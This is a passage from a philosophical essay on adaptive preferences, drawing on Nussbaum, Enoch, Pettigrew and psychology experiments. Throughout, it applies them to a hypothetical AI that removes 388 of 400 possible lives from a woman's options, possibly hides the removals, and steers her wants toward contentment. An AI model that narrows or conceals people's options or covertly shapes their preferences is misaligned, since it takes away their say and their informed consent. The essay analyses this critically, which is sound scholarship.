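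This refutes anyone who claims to correct preferences neutrally. It is weaker against someone who admits that fair conditions, such as equal respect and the absence of threats, are themselves values, but thinks that people could work out the rest under those conditions. Nussbaum partly accepts this second view. She expects a fair procedure to lead to much the same list, and she would doubt the list if it didn't. She had given little weight to property rights, for instance, until Indian women told her how much owning land mattered to them.

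### What the preference is for

Elster judges a preference by how it arose, while Nussbaum looks at what it is for. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave that up when she saw that she couldn't be, much as children stop wanting to fly. By Elster's standard this looks like sour grapes, but she sees nothing to regret in it. Elster admired industrial workers for wanting more than they could get, and Nussbaum thinks his admiration was justified only because they wanted things that people have a right to. A widow who has never expected good health hasn't given up a desire for it, so Elster's test doesn't apply to her, but Nussbaum can still say what she lacks.

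Nussbaum's list of central capabilities has ten items: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks a just society secures each of them to every citizen up to a threshold, which different countries may set somewhat differently, and can't make up for neglecting one by providing more of another. In her view, a society choosing its basic principles should disregard a habitual preference for going without something on the list, but not an equally habitual preference for having it. She can treat the two differently because she doesn't object to habit as such. She thinks a lack of food or education would matter in itself even if someone could reliably train people to be happy with very little.

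Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by requiring only that people have the capabilities and leaving them to decide whether to use them. The Amish think it wrong to take part in politics, but they can support a right to vote that they won't exercise. She also describes Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed a campaign to make veiling compulsory.

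Nussbaum finds some confirmation in how rarely people who gain these capabilities want to lose them. Women who learn to read, for example, don't wish to return to illiteracy, which suggests they have learned something and have not just adapted to new surroundings. She raises the objection that any regime could justify itself by pointing to desires it had produced. She answers that culture can blunt the desires for food, health, security and the use of one's reason but can't remove them entirely. That is plausible for hunger but less clearly true of political participation.

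### Making the best of bad options

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, denies that these women had adapted their preferences. Baber distinguishes desire, a felt craving, from preference, a disposition to choose one thing over another given the relevant information. A person may not crave something she would choose if it were available. On this view, Jayamma ranks a better job first, her present job without resentment second, and her present job with resentment last. Because she can't get the first, she sensibly settles for the second.

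Vasanti likewise ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and homelessness last. She stayed because she thought the first was impossible, and she left once she knew that her family would, contrary to custom, take her back. Baber contrasts her with the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, whose preferences really had changed. One of them begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and some defended their captors even after being freed. But Nussbaum's women took better options as soon as they believed they were available, so utilitarians who count informed preferences rather than contentment can explain why the women were badly off.

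This is convincing about Vasanti and the women near Mahabubnagar, but harder to judge in Jayamma's case. Baber accuses Nussbaum of speculating about what went on in Jayamma's mind, but Baber's ranking is speculation too. The ranking also leaves out part of Nussbaum's claim, that Jayamma didn't see the low pay as a wrong done to her. Jayamma could have wanted more money without thinking anybody owed it to her.

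Baber also defines relevant information broadly, to include knowing that other moral codes exist. In Nigeria the share of women who said a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suspects that many women in such surveys report the local rules, and that education and access to media show them that other people live differently. But a woman could also learn of codes harsher than her own. If learning about those doesn't count as becoming better informed, Nussbaum's question to Harsanyi applies to Baber too.

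### When contentment is not adaptation

Like Nussbaum, Serene Khader is interested in what people's preferences are for. In a definition quoted in the LibreTexts chapter, she describes an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that we don't think they would have formed in conditions that do. Khader warns of three mistakes in applying the term. Observers may treat a lack of options as a fact about someone's psychology, overlook a trade-off the person is making, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. If Baber is right, Nussbaum made the first mistake about Jayamma and the second about Vasanti.

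Calling a preference adaptive doesn't necessarily mean that the person has been fooled or can't choose. Begon gives the example of a woman who chooses genital cutting so that she can marry, in a place where marriage is the way to economic security and status. She may have reasoned well, and the problem is the situation that makes this a sensible choice. Khader recommends that aid workers who suspect adaptation talk with the people concerned, find out how the preference affects their lives, and look with them for ways to change things.

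Growing evidence suggests that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many non-disabled people find this so surprising that it is called the "disability paradox". An easy explanation is that disabled people have adapted to a misfortune, but Elizabeth Barnes replies that such explanations, when misapplied, "can simply entrench pre-existing biases". If an observer takes complaints as proof that disability is bad and contentment as proof of adaptation, nothing a disabled person says could change the observer's mind.

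Some disabled people refuse a cure they are offered. Unlike the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, they turn down something within reach, which is fairly good evidence that they haven't merely resigned themselves to being disabled. It isn't conclusive, because someone disabled from birth hasn't tried the alternative. Nussbaum's list of capabilities does not require anyone to treat their contentment as a mistake. She points out that wheelchair users finish marathons faster than runners, and that the lack of ramps and lifts is mostly what keeps them from getting around. A person can be content with her body and still justly complain that a building has no ramp or lift.

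Begon concludes that no single account of adaptive preference works for every purpose. A person may judge reliably how well her life is going but not what society owes her, or the reverse.

### Mara above every threshold

Suppose that each of Mara's 12 lives secures everything on Nussbaum's list. Then her liking for the school is consistent with her flourishing, so it doesn't meet Khader's first condition and isn't an adaptive preference. Baber would ask whether Mara, if she knew all the relevant facts, would choose one of the 388 lives the AI left out if it were available. If the AI has kept her favourite, she would not. Baber values autonomy only as a means to satisfying preferences, so the only loss Baber could find is that Mara would prefer to have drawn up the menu herself.

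Nussbaum cannot object to the mere loss of 388 possible lives either. She doesn't think society must secure every freedom, and she counts the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet as neither very bad nor very good. The fact that someone took the ship away from Mara doesn't give Nussbaum grounds to object. She was content to lose the opera because singing at that level isn't something people have a right to, and neither is sailing. When she asks what the preference is for, the answer is the same whether the obstacle is a lack of talent or an AI.

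But it matters why the AI removed those lives. If it removed the monastery because monks own nothing, or a hermit's hut because hermits have no company, it confused having a capability with using it. Nussbaum wants people to have property rights and the chance of friendship, and to be free to give them up. An AI that offers only lives in which people make full use of every capability on her list is doing what she calls dragooning people, even if all 12 lives are excellent. Removing the monastery would also restrict religious freedom, which is on the list.

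Practical reason, the sixth item, means being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on the planning of one's life. Mara did reflect, but if the AI hid the other 388 lives from her, she planned her life with a false idea of what was possible. Nussbaum adds that the list covers people's actual options as well as their inner abilities, so letting Mara think about the sea would not be enough. But Nussbaum doesn't say how many options are enough, and 12 varied ones might be.

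The tenth item, control over one's environment, raises more difficulty for the AI. It includes being able to take part effectively in "political choices that govern one's life". If the AI selects menus for a whole population, few political choices could govern people's lives more. Nussbaum insists that a right on paper isn't enough, so citizens who could vote about everything except the menus would arguably fall below the threshold. The AI could not make up for this with better health or more interesting work. Unless people have some effective say over the selection, the 12 lives were never above every threshold. The argument is weaker if the AI selects only for Mara, as a parent might, because that is hardly a political choice. Nussbaum does, however, extend her account to what happens inside families.

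Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* gives a different reason to think that control matters. Breakey defends people who give up wants they can't fulfil, but notes that people who find that nothing they do makes any difference tend not to adapt happily, and instead become passive and stop treating their own wishes as reasons to act. This may mean that everyone needs some control over their life, and that nobody can adapt away that need. Even so, Mara has little to complain of, because her 12 lives seem to meet the need. She runs the school, makes friends and is happy.

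Sen refuses to draw up a list of capabilities. He treats them as instances of a general good of freedom, which Nussbaum criticises, but this lets him count the removal of the 388 as some loss to Mara even when she is above every threshold. His view doesn't determine how large the loss is, or whether it would be smaller if a drought had caused it.

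## When a preference's history weakens the choice made on it

Nussbaum can say whether Mara's life lacks something that people have a right to, but not whether a choice made within a good life is fully Mara's own. Suppose she now really prefers the village school to the sailing ship that the AI removed, and stands by this preference on reflection. Several philosophers think such a preference can still have a flaw in its origin that weakens any choice she bases on it, but they disagree about what the flaw is.

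Enoch explains why a preference's history also matters to other people. A person's consent can make it permissible for them to do something that would otherwise be wrong, such as taking her property. Consent has this power because people need it to run their own lives. If a preference isn't really hers, consent based on it may have less of that power.

### Causes that have to stay hidden

Colburn, who thinks Elster failed to explain why adaptation is worse than character planning, looks for the flaw in what explains the preference. His argument goes roughly like this:

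1. An autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision.
2. When someone wants something, her own account of why she wants it usually forms part of the true explanation. If a man says he plays the harp because playing it well is worthwhile, an informed observer will mention that belief too.
3. Sometimes the true explanation is necessarily hidden from the person, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew it. Her own account then explains nothing, so she hasn't decided for herself.
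4. Adaptation always works like this. The fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour if he knows that he thinks so only because he can't reach them.

Colburn calls such influences covert. An influence isn't covert merely because the person doesn't know that it caused the want. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) imagines waking up with a wish to climb Ben Nevis and not knowing why. Perhaps he saw a photograph of it. Nothing is wrong with this wish, since he could find out about the photograph and still want to climb the mountain.

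His contrasting example is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, too fast for anyone to notice. (The researcher behind the original story later admitted faking it.) A viewer who finds out may stop wanting ice cream, be stuck with a craving she would rather not have, or find that she has good reasons of her own to want it. In the last case, Colburn says the frames no longer explain her preference. So in all three cases, the frames can't explain a sincere preference once she knows about them.

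Character planning isn't covert, because the planner knows that she is changing her wants and why. Colburn even allows that someone who has failed to change her wants might ask an expert in covert methods to change them, since her decision to ask would be open. Mara didn't ask anyone to change hers.

Colburn's verdict on Mara doesn't depend on whether the AI told her about the 388 lives it removed. The fox knew that he couldn't reach the grapes, but not that this was why he thought badly of them. Similarly, even if the AI announces every removal, Mara may talk herself out of wanting a life at sea without noticing, and her preference would then have a covert cause. Nor does a secret selection always corrupt a preference. If Mara learned about the ship tomorrow and still loved the school for the reasons she gives today, the selection merely happened to be hidden, like the photograph.

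Colburn still has more reason to worry when the AI hides the removals than when it announces them. If Mara knows what the AI removed, she can ask herself whether losing the ship has lowered her opinion of sailing, but if she believes there were only ever 12 lives to choose from, she has no reason to ask. And if the AI hides the removals because she would stop loving the school if she knew about them, her preference depends on her ignorance.

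Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denies that Colburn's argument shows anything wrong with covertly influenced preferences. He suspects Colburn of confusing the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it. The frames may have caused a viewer to want ice cream, but its taste can still be a good reason to want it. He also distinguishes what started a preference from what sustains it. If a viewer learns about the frames and still wants ice cream, the frames are still what started her preference.

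Colburn could respond by adding the condition that covert influence spoils a preference only if the person would repudiate the preference on learning about the influence. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn would welcome this condition, which would bring Colburn's view close to his own. In 2009 Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes them from the irrational ones. He later added that the person must reflect both on the preference and on how she came to have it. Applied to Mara, this means telling her everything, giving her time to think, and accepting her judgment of the preference.

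But her answer may depend on when someone asks her. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who is firmly against adopting a child, and whose government pushes them into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. Within months they love the child so much that when they learn about the government's methods, they are glad it used them. Even so, the government seems to have violated their autonomy. Asking people beforehand isn't a good test either, because many people who freely become parents would earlier have rejected the priorities that parenthood gives them.

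Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that an adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another. At twenty, Mara may long for the sea and resent the AI, but at forty she may be unable to imagine leaving her pupils. She could be sincere and fully informed both times, so Bruckner would need a reason to prefer one answer over the other.

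### Causes that wrong the person

Enoch doubts that anyone can settle the matter by looking only inside the person. He considers a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. If she identifies completely with this preference and has no desire to rebel, that seems to make her less autonomous, not more.

He also denies that the flaw lies in what she prefers. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the good one would still not be quite her own. And a woman who goes hungry out of love, in a place where nobody expects it of her, might be autonomous.

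That leaves the causes of the preference, but every preference has some causes outside the person. Enoch could list the bad causes, such as coercion and perhaps manipulation, but a list wouldn't explain what they have in common. He also doubts that anyone can define them without appealing to morality. So he proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violated the person's rights shaped it "in the appropriate way". Someone who acts on such a preference lets the people who wronged her shape her life.

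By this criterion, the fox in the fable has lost no autonomy, because nobody wronged him. But suppose he was entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, and Aesop took them away for the sake of the story. If the fox then stopped wanting them, his new preference would not be autonomous.

Enoch adds several qualifications, most of which affect Mara:

- The injustice has to matter *as* an injustice. If kidnappers hold someone for years in a room containing a piano, and he comes to love playing it, his love of the piano is not suspect. Enoch admits that he can't state a general rule for such cases.
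- An injustice counts even when other considerations outweigh it. If the AI wronged Mara slightly in order to benefit her greatly, it may have been justified, but her preference would still not be fully hers.
- Autonomy comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the larger its part in producing the preference. If something else would have produced the same preference anyway, it may be autonomous after all.
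- People can later make such a preference their own, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its origin and endorsing it nevertheless.

Injustice can make a preference less autonomous, and Enoch mentions that false beliefs and inner conflict can too. But he thinks that if someone settles for little without any injustice or inner conflict, the resulting preferences "may have no autonomy deficit whatsoever". Suppose the AI had every right to remove the ship, and Mara came to prefer the school because the ship was gone. If she is at peace with this and believes nothing false about it, Enoch has no complaint about her autonomy. On this view, adapting to limits that someone else justly set would not by itself make a preference less autonomous. Colburn would still object if she had adapted without knowing it.

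For Enoch, the verdict on Mara depends on whether the AI's limits are just, and her story doesn't settle that. The AI's good intentions and good judgment don't by themselves make its limits just, because a person can take what belongs to someone else with good intentions and good results. Enoch also rules out the circular argument that the limits are unjust because they make Mara's preference less autonomous, and that her preference is less autonomous because the limits are unjust.

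He does allow an earlier violation of autonomy to count as the injustice. If Mara was entitled to the final say over which lives she could choose from, the AI wronged her when it narrowed her options, and this casts doubt on the preferences she formed as a result. If she was four years old at the time, she may not have been entitled to that say.

### What Mara's choice permits

Some people keep their old preferences and take the best option left. Enoch returns to the teenager who would most like to compose, and supposes she chooses philosophy over law while still ranking music first. She has consented to philosophy rather than law, but not to being unable to compose. If somebody had deprived her of a career in music, her choice of philosophy would not make that less wrong.

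Similarly, when Mara chooses the school over the orchard, she doesn't give the AI permission to have removed the ship, whether or not her preferences adapted.

Adaptation does matter if the AI later asks Mara to approve its removal of the ship. In another version of Enoch's example, the teenager really has come to prefer philosophy to music, and she lets someone take her instruments. Taking them is not theft if her preference changed because she lacked the talent to compose, but her permission may not have its full force if it changed because someone lied to her about her prospects. The same goes for Mara if she stopped wanting the ship because the AI unjustly removed it. Even if she sincerely told the AI it was welcome to the ship, her permission would not fully excuse the removal.

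Enoch also reaches a conclusion he calls dangerous. To the extent that injustice shaped a preference, the usual autonomy-based reason not to interfere with choices based on it weakens, and may disappear. He stresses that this is not itself a reason to interfere, and that there may be practical reasons not to. The person also keeps her claim to have the last word. In Mara's case that claim has to be strong, because without it an AI that had wronged her once, and so shaped her wants, would face a weaker objection to overruling her the next time.

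### Two worries about the appeal to injustice

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, agrees that the origin of a preference matters but doubts that injustice is the right thing to look for. In his first counterexample, a gay man in a severely homophobic society prides himself on solving his own problems. He can't end the intimidation and attacks alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time, working with others becomes one of the things he values most, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. This preference seems to be his own even though oppression produced it.

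In the second case, a society credits men with innate wisdom and lets boys do as they please, but criticizes and punishes girls when they are selfish or cruel. The girls come to value these restrictions and grow up with better values than the boys. Pettigrew thinks the society treats women unjustly, but he is reluctant to say that the women's preferences lack any autonomy.

Enoch could reply that the activist is like the kidnapped pianist. The activist would presumably have learned to love working with others if he had been fighting floods instead of homophobia, so the injustice of the obstacle is incidental. This is harder to say about the women, who came to value restrictions that their society unjustly placed on them alone. The reply also relies on the words "in the appropriate way", which Enoch explains mostly by example.

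Pettigrew's other worry is that the account is circular. Whether a society is unjust depends partly on whether its people get what they want, leaving out any wants that are adaptive in the bad way. But according to Enoch, whether a want is adaptive in the bad way depends partly on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward pursuing their own interests. Each sex comes to want, in moderation, what its roles provide, and everyone is satisfied. If the society is just, these wants are acceptable and satisfying them counts in its favour, but if it is unjust, they are suspect and satisfying them counts for nothing. Both descriptions are consistent, and Pettigrew fears that no fact determines which is true.

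An AI that gives Mara 12 lives, and so leads her to want what they contain, could be such a system. We can avoid the circularity if we can judge whether the limits are just by something other than satisfied wants. If the AI had removed the chance of an education, for instance, it would have wronged Mara by the standard of Nussbaum's list. But if her 12 lives meet every threshold on the list, the main remaining ground for objecting is a right to the final say over which lives are on offer, and people disagree about whether she has one. So the worry about circularity is most serious when the AI has chosen the 12 lives well.

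### Room to make up one's own mind

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew considers consent that rests on genuine, endorsed preferences whose content is perfectly acceptable. If such consent can still be less than fully effective, he argues, the reason must lie in the history of the preferences. Outside influence alone can't be the reason, since it affects nearly all preferences. He supposes that the trouble arises from strong social pressure in unjust conditions. Some preferences formed under such pressure can support effective consent and others can't, and his own explanation is that it depends on the mechanism that formed them.

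Pettigrew describes someone whose family punished them whenever they sought anything for their own enjoyment. They come to prefer that other people have what they want, because someone who really has the preferences the family requires won't slip up and be punished. When they offer a guest an ornament, the guest does some wrong by taking it. He also describes a patient whose schools, films and politicians all taught that only productive lives are valuable. The patient agrees to an operation that might kill them but might let them go on working. Pettigrew thinks neither person's consent is completely effective.

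Another example is Holt, who has never wanted children and has one only to escape pressure from an unjust society and an insistent partner. While raising the child, Holt comes to see imaginative play, which once seemed dull and repetitive, as a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective. He compares Holt to a woman in Iris Murdoch's example who at first finds her daughter-in-law unpolished but, after thinking about her more carefully, finds her refreshingly simple. In both cases the preference changed because the person paid attention to its object.

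Pettigrew explains the difference by how much room each mechanism leaves for agency. Threats leave a person little room to decide what to want. The patient has room but lacks resources, such as access to other ways of thinking. Holt was forced into contact with a child but then made up their own mind.

This doesn't excuse the people who pressured Holt to have the first child, just as the adoptive parent's gratitude doesn't excuse the government. A preference can be a person's own even if nobody had the right to do what led to it. So if Mara learned to love the school by teaching there, her love of it is probably her own, but that doesn't mean the AI was entitled to remove the ship.

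It also doesn't follow that her preference for the school *over the ship* is her own. She can discover what is good about teaching by paying attention to the school, but she has not done the same for sailing. If she has a low opinion of sailing only because she had no reason to consider it, she has not decided which is better. The AI could help by letting her talk to sailors or spend a month on board. If it never told her about the other lives, she resembles the patient, who was free to think but had too little information.

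Pettigrew mentions pressure from a just society but sets it aside as a separate question. Mara's case raises that question if the AI is entitled to set the menu. His explanation would seem to apply here too, since a threat from a just society leaves a person no more room than a threat from an unjust one. But a just society also punishes children for cruelty, and few people think this makes their kindness as adults any less their own. Pettigrew's example of the girls with the stricter upbringing supports the same view. Perhaps injustice matters after all, or perhaps a good upbringing is different because it also gets children to notice whom they hurt. If the second explanation is right, a just menu-setter can still shape preferences badly by relying on penalties and never giving Mara reasons that she can examine.

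### Whether adaptation is the trouble

Colburn objects to hidden causes, Enoch to injustice, and Pettigrew to mechanisms that leave people too little room, but none of them objects to adaptation as such. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. On his view, adaptation therefore gives no reason to revise a theory that respects people's preferences.

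The cases in this debate mostly support him. Each of the flaws also occurs without adaptation. The cinema audience hasn't lost any options, and Pettigrew's patient believed what everyone around them said. Adaptation can also occur without these flaws, as when a person loses interest in composing because she lacks the talent for it, and knows this.

Enoch identifies the best candidate for a flaw in adaptation itself. A good reason to prefer philosophy to music is normally about philosophy or music. Someone who has adapted prefers philosophy because it is painful to go on wanting music, and that reason is about the wanting. Enoch compares this to believing the number of stars is even because somebody will pay you to believe it. He thinks this makes adaptive preferences always somewhat irrational, though he grants that not everyone accepts the principle behind his argument. But he also thinks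 adapting can be very sensible, and that this kind of irrationality doesn't make a preference any less one's own. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) answers Dorsey with a psychological and semantic account of what is wrong with these preferences. If the fault is only irrationality, it would show that Mara has reasoned badly, not that she has lost control of her life.

If Dorsey is right, Mara's preferences are not objectionable just because they fit her menu, and failing Elster's reversal test would not by itself show that anything is wrong. Adaptation would still matter as evidence, because a preference that reversed when the menu changed is a good reason to ask who changed the menu, by what right, and what they told the person.

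Dorsey's argument also doesn't affect the complaint that Mara never consented to losing the 388 lives, because that complaint doesn't depend on what happened to her wants. If the AI wronged her by removing the ship, it did so whether or not she still longs for the sea, though she is much more likely to object if she does.

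## How restrictions and their designers change what people want

The fox in the fable decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach, but he could just as well have wanted them more. Psychologists have a theory for each reaction. In rationalisation, people play down what they have lost and view the restriction favourably. In reactance, they resent the restriction and value the lost freedom more. In a 1966 experiment, for example, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift.

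### Certain restrictions and doubtful ones

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's reaction to a restriction depends on how final it is. They noticed that most research on rationalisation dealt with things that had already happened or definitely would. In research on reactance, people usually had a way round the restriction. For example, people who couldn't have the record as a gift could still buy it in a shop.

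In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. The rest read that it would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them. Students told that the law was certain were more favourable to the limits than the control group, while those told that it was only probable were less favourable. Both reactions appeared only among students who often drove in the city.

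The students may have inferred that a law nobody opposed must be good. To test this, the researchers told 258 Americans about a ban on using mobile phones while driving, set in the United States for half of them and in India for the other half. Both versions contained the same clues about the law's quality, but only the American ban would restrict the readers. People who read that the ban was certain to take effect at home attached less importance to using a phone while driving than people who read that it was certain to take effect in India, while those who read that it might not take effect at home attached more. It made little difference whether the chance of officials voting the ban down was small or reasonable.

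These are reactions to a few sentences on a screen, and the second experiment had only about 32 people in each of its eight groups. *Turning Restriction Into Change*, a 2019 experiment on an environmental initiative, found no clear reactance to either an absolute or a less absolute mandate. Reactance averaged 2.13 when the initiative was voluntary, and 2.28 and 2.51 in the two mandatory versions, but an experiment with about 110 participants could easily have missed a modest effect. Laurin and her co-authors also expect exceptions, and doubt that people would rationalise a sudden announcement that the state would arrange all marriages.

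Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they were too mentally busy to think about it.

If these findings carry over to Mara, a well-meaning AI may have to choose between giving her more control and keeping her content. Suppose it tells her that she can ask for the 388 removed lives back, but that it will probably refuse. She then has more control than if they were gone for good, but she is more likely to resent the restriction and miss the ship. An AI that cared only about her contentment would have a reason to make every removal final and draw as little attention to it as possible.

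### Before and after a rule takes effect

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared people's attitudes just before and just after real changes took effect. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before the city banned plastic water bottles in 2014 and 50 during the following week. The later group was more positive about the ban.

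Her next study concerned Ontario's 2015 ban on smoking in parks and on the patios of bars and restaurants. The 248 smokers reported twice how often they had smoked in those places. The second survey came two days before the ban for 127 of them and two days after it for the other 121. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, smokers whose second survey came before the ban gave the same frequency both times, while those surveyed after it gave a lower figure than they had earlier. The second group seem to have revised their memory of how much they were losing. This is stronger evidence than the San Francisco survey, because each smoker's earlier answer provides a comparison.

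Laurin also asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, and again shortly before and shortly after his inauguration in January 2017. People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him after the inauguration as to become more negative. This included people who said they had learned nothing new about him and people who disapproved of how he had handled the inauguration. People could not choose whether to live under the new president, and they had known for weeks that he would take office. Laurin argues that an outcome becomes psychologically real on the day it begins, and people then stop trying to change the situation and start adjusting their response to it.

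In seven studies described by Becker (2025), Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm found a similar pattern but explain it differently. They used surveys from around the time of workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands. They then asked people in Britain and Germany about measures such as a vaccine mandate and taxes on meat and alcohol. Half heard that the measure was about to begin, and half that it had been in place for a year. Resistance was much stronger in the first group. The researchers think people focus on their personal losses before a change and pay more attention to the benefits for society afterwards. When the researchers emphasised those benefits in advance, fewer people rejected the measure.

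Elster would want to know whether such people have learned something or resigned themselves. The participants had not learned from living under the rule, because it was imaginary. But if Granulo and his co-authors are right, the participants hadn't necessarily deceived themselves either. They may have exaggerated their losses beforehand or overlooked them afterwards, and the change in attitude doesn't show which. So Mara's later opinion of the AI's selection isn't necessarily the distorted one.

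### Liking what one has chosen

Mara also chose one of the 12 lives, and choosing may have changed what she likes. The psychologist Jack Brehm tested this in 1956 with a method now called the free-choice paradigm. People rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two they rated or ranked similarly, then rate or rank the whole set again. On average the chosen object rises and the rejected one falls, which psychologists call spreading. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has turned down an attractive object feels better if she decides it wasn't so attractive.

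Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the method would find spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Their simplest illustration uses other researchers' experiment on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Suppose a child seems to like an apple, a banana and a cherry equally. She chooses the apple over the banana, and then has to choose between the banana and the cherry. If rejecting the banana has made her like it less, she should choose it less than half the time. In the experiment, which used things like stickers, children chose the rejected item 37% of the time.

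But the child may have had slight preferences all along. There are six ways to rank three fruits, and the apple beats the banana in three of them: apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The banana beats the cherry in only the first of these. So once we know that the child chose the apple over the banana, we should expect her to choose the banana over the cherry about a third of the time, even if her preferences never change.

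The same reasoning applies to rankings, if they measure preferences imperfectly. In an example with invented numbers, everyone in a group ranks print A two places above print B. Their preferences are stable, so on average they still put A two places above B when they rank the prints again. But 75% of them choose A, and they rank it three places above B the second time. The other 25% choose B, and they rank A one place below B. The average gap is still two, because 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2. Yet the chosen print has gained one place relative to the other among the people who chose A, and three places among those who chose B. The average "spreading" is 1.5 places, although the choice only revealed which print each person already preferred and did not change anyone's preferences.

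Chen and Risen tested this on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made that choice between the two rankings, as usual. The other half made it after the second ranking, so it couldn't have influenced either ranking. The spreading was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, not a significant difference. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would definitely receive the print they chose. The spreading was then 1.94 and 0.94, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance, so choosing may have had some effect of its own.

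Alós-Ferrer and Shi's *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* later showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong as stated, though part of it can be saved. The practical warning still held, and researchers redesigned their experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium, and no sign that unpublished failures explained it.

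Some of the redesigned experiments also varied who did the choosing. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Tali Sharot and colleagues had people rate holiday destinations before and after a blind choice that their existing preferences couldn't guide. Ratings changed when people made the choice themselves, but not when a computer made it for them. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a follow-up in which people chose between similar destinations and still rated the chosen ones higher three years later, again only if they had made the choice themselves.

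The evidence is more mixed than the average suggests. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) paired a real-money lottery with another that was plainly better or plainly worse, so that almost everyone would take or reject the first one whatever their tastes. People later chose the lotteries they had taken about as often as those they had rejected. A related idea in dissonance theory is that people who write an essay against their own opinion will move towards the essay's position if they felt free to refuse. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people, and the freedom to refuse made no significant difference.

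Lotteries have exact values, while people often have only vague preferences between holidays. Ways of life are surely more like holidays. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that choosing changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. If so, Mara will probably like the school a little more because she chose it rather than having it assigned by the AI. That gives anyone who sets the menu, well-meaning or not, a reason to offer a choice even when little depends on it.

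### Feeling free

Mara feels free, and magicians have known for centuries how to produce that feeling. In a *force*, the magician ensures that a spectator gets a particular card while believing that she picked it. Jay Olson, a psychologist and magician, tested one such trick with colleagues in *Influencing Choice Without Awareness* (2015). The magician flipped through a deck so that one card stayed visible slightly longer than the others, and asked the person to pick a card. The person picked that card in 98% of cases, and only 9% noticed any influence.

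The psychologists Alice Pailhès and Gustav Kuhn have studied other forces. In one, the performer works hints at the three of diamonds into his words and gestures. Many people then think of that card, say they felt free, and can't explain why they thought of it. In another, called the magician's choice, the magician lets the person decide but controls what happens as a result. He lays down two cards and asks her to pick one. If she picks the card he wants her to have, she keeps it, and if she picks the other, he discards it and leaves her with the first. People generally miss the inconsistency and feel that they controlled the outcome.

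Johansson (2013) tested whether people's preferences changed after they were given an option they had rejected. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. When they later chose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick the ones they had originally rejected. They also rated those faces as more attractive, in part because they wrongly believed they had chosen them.

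The choices in these experiments hardly matter to anyone, and forcing a career would be much harder than forcing a card. But the experiments show that a person can feel completely free while someone else determines what she gets, because her feeling depends on what she notices, and the magician arranges that. Mara's feeling of freedom is therefore poor evidence that the AI hasn't steered her, particularly since the AI knows her far better than a magician knows a volunteer. Her feeling is better evidence that the AI didn't threaten her, because people notice threats.

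### Can anyone implant wants on purpose?

The experimenters changed small preferences deliberately. Lukes and Elster disagreed about whether rulers can do the same with large ones. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes distinguished three ways of having power over people: winning when interests openly conflict, keeping grievances off the agenda, and shaping what people think and want so that they have no grievance, perhaps because they can't imagine an alternative or believe that the existing order is natural. He called the third way the "supreme exercise of power" and thought it the most effective because it prevents conflict from arising.

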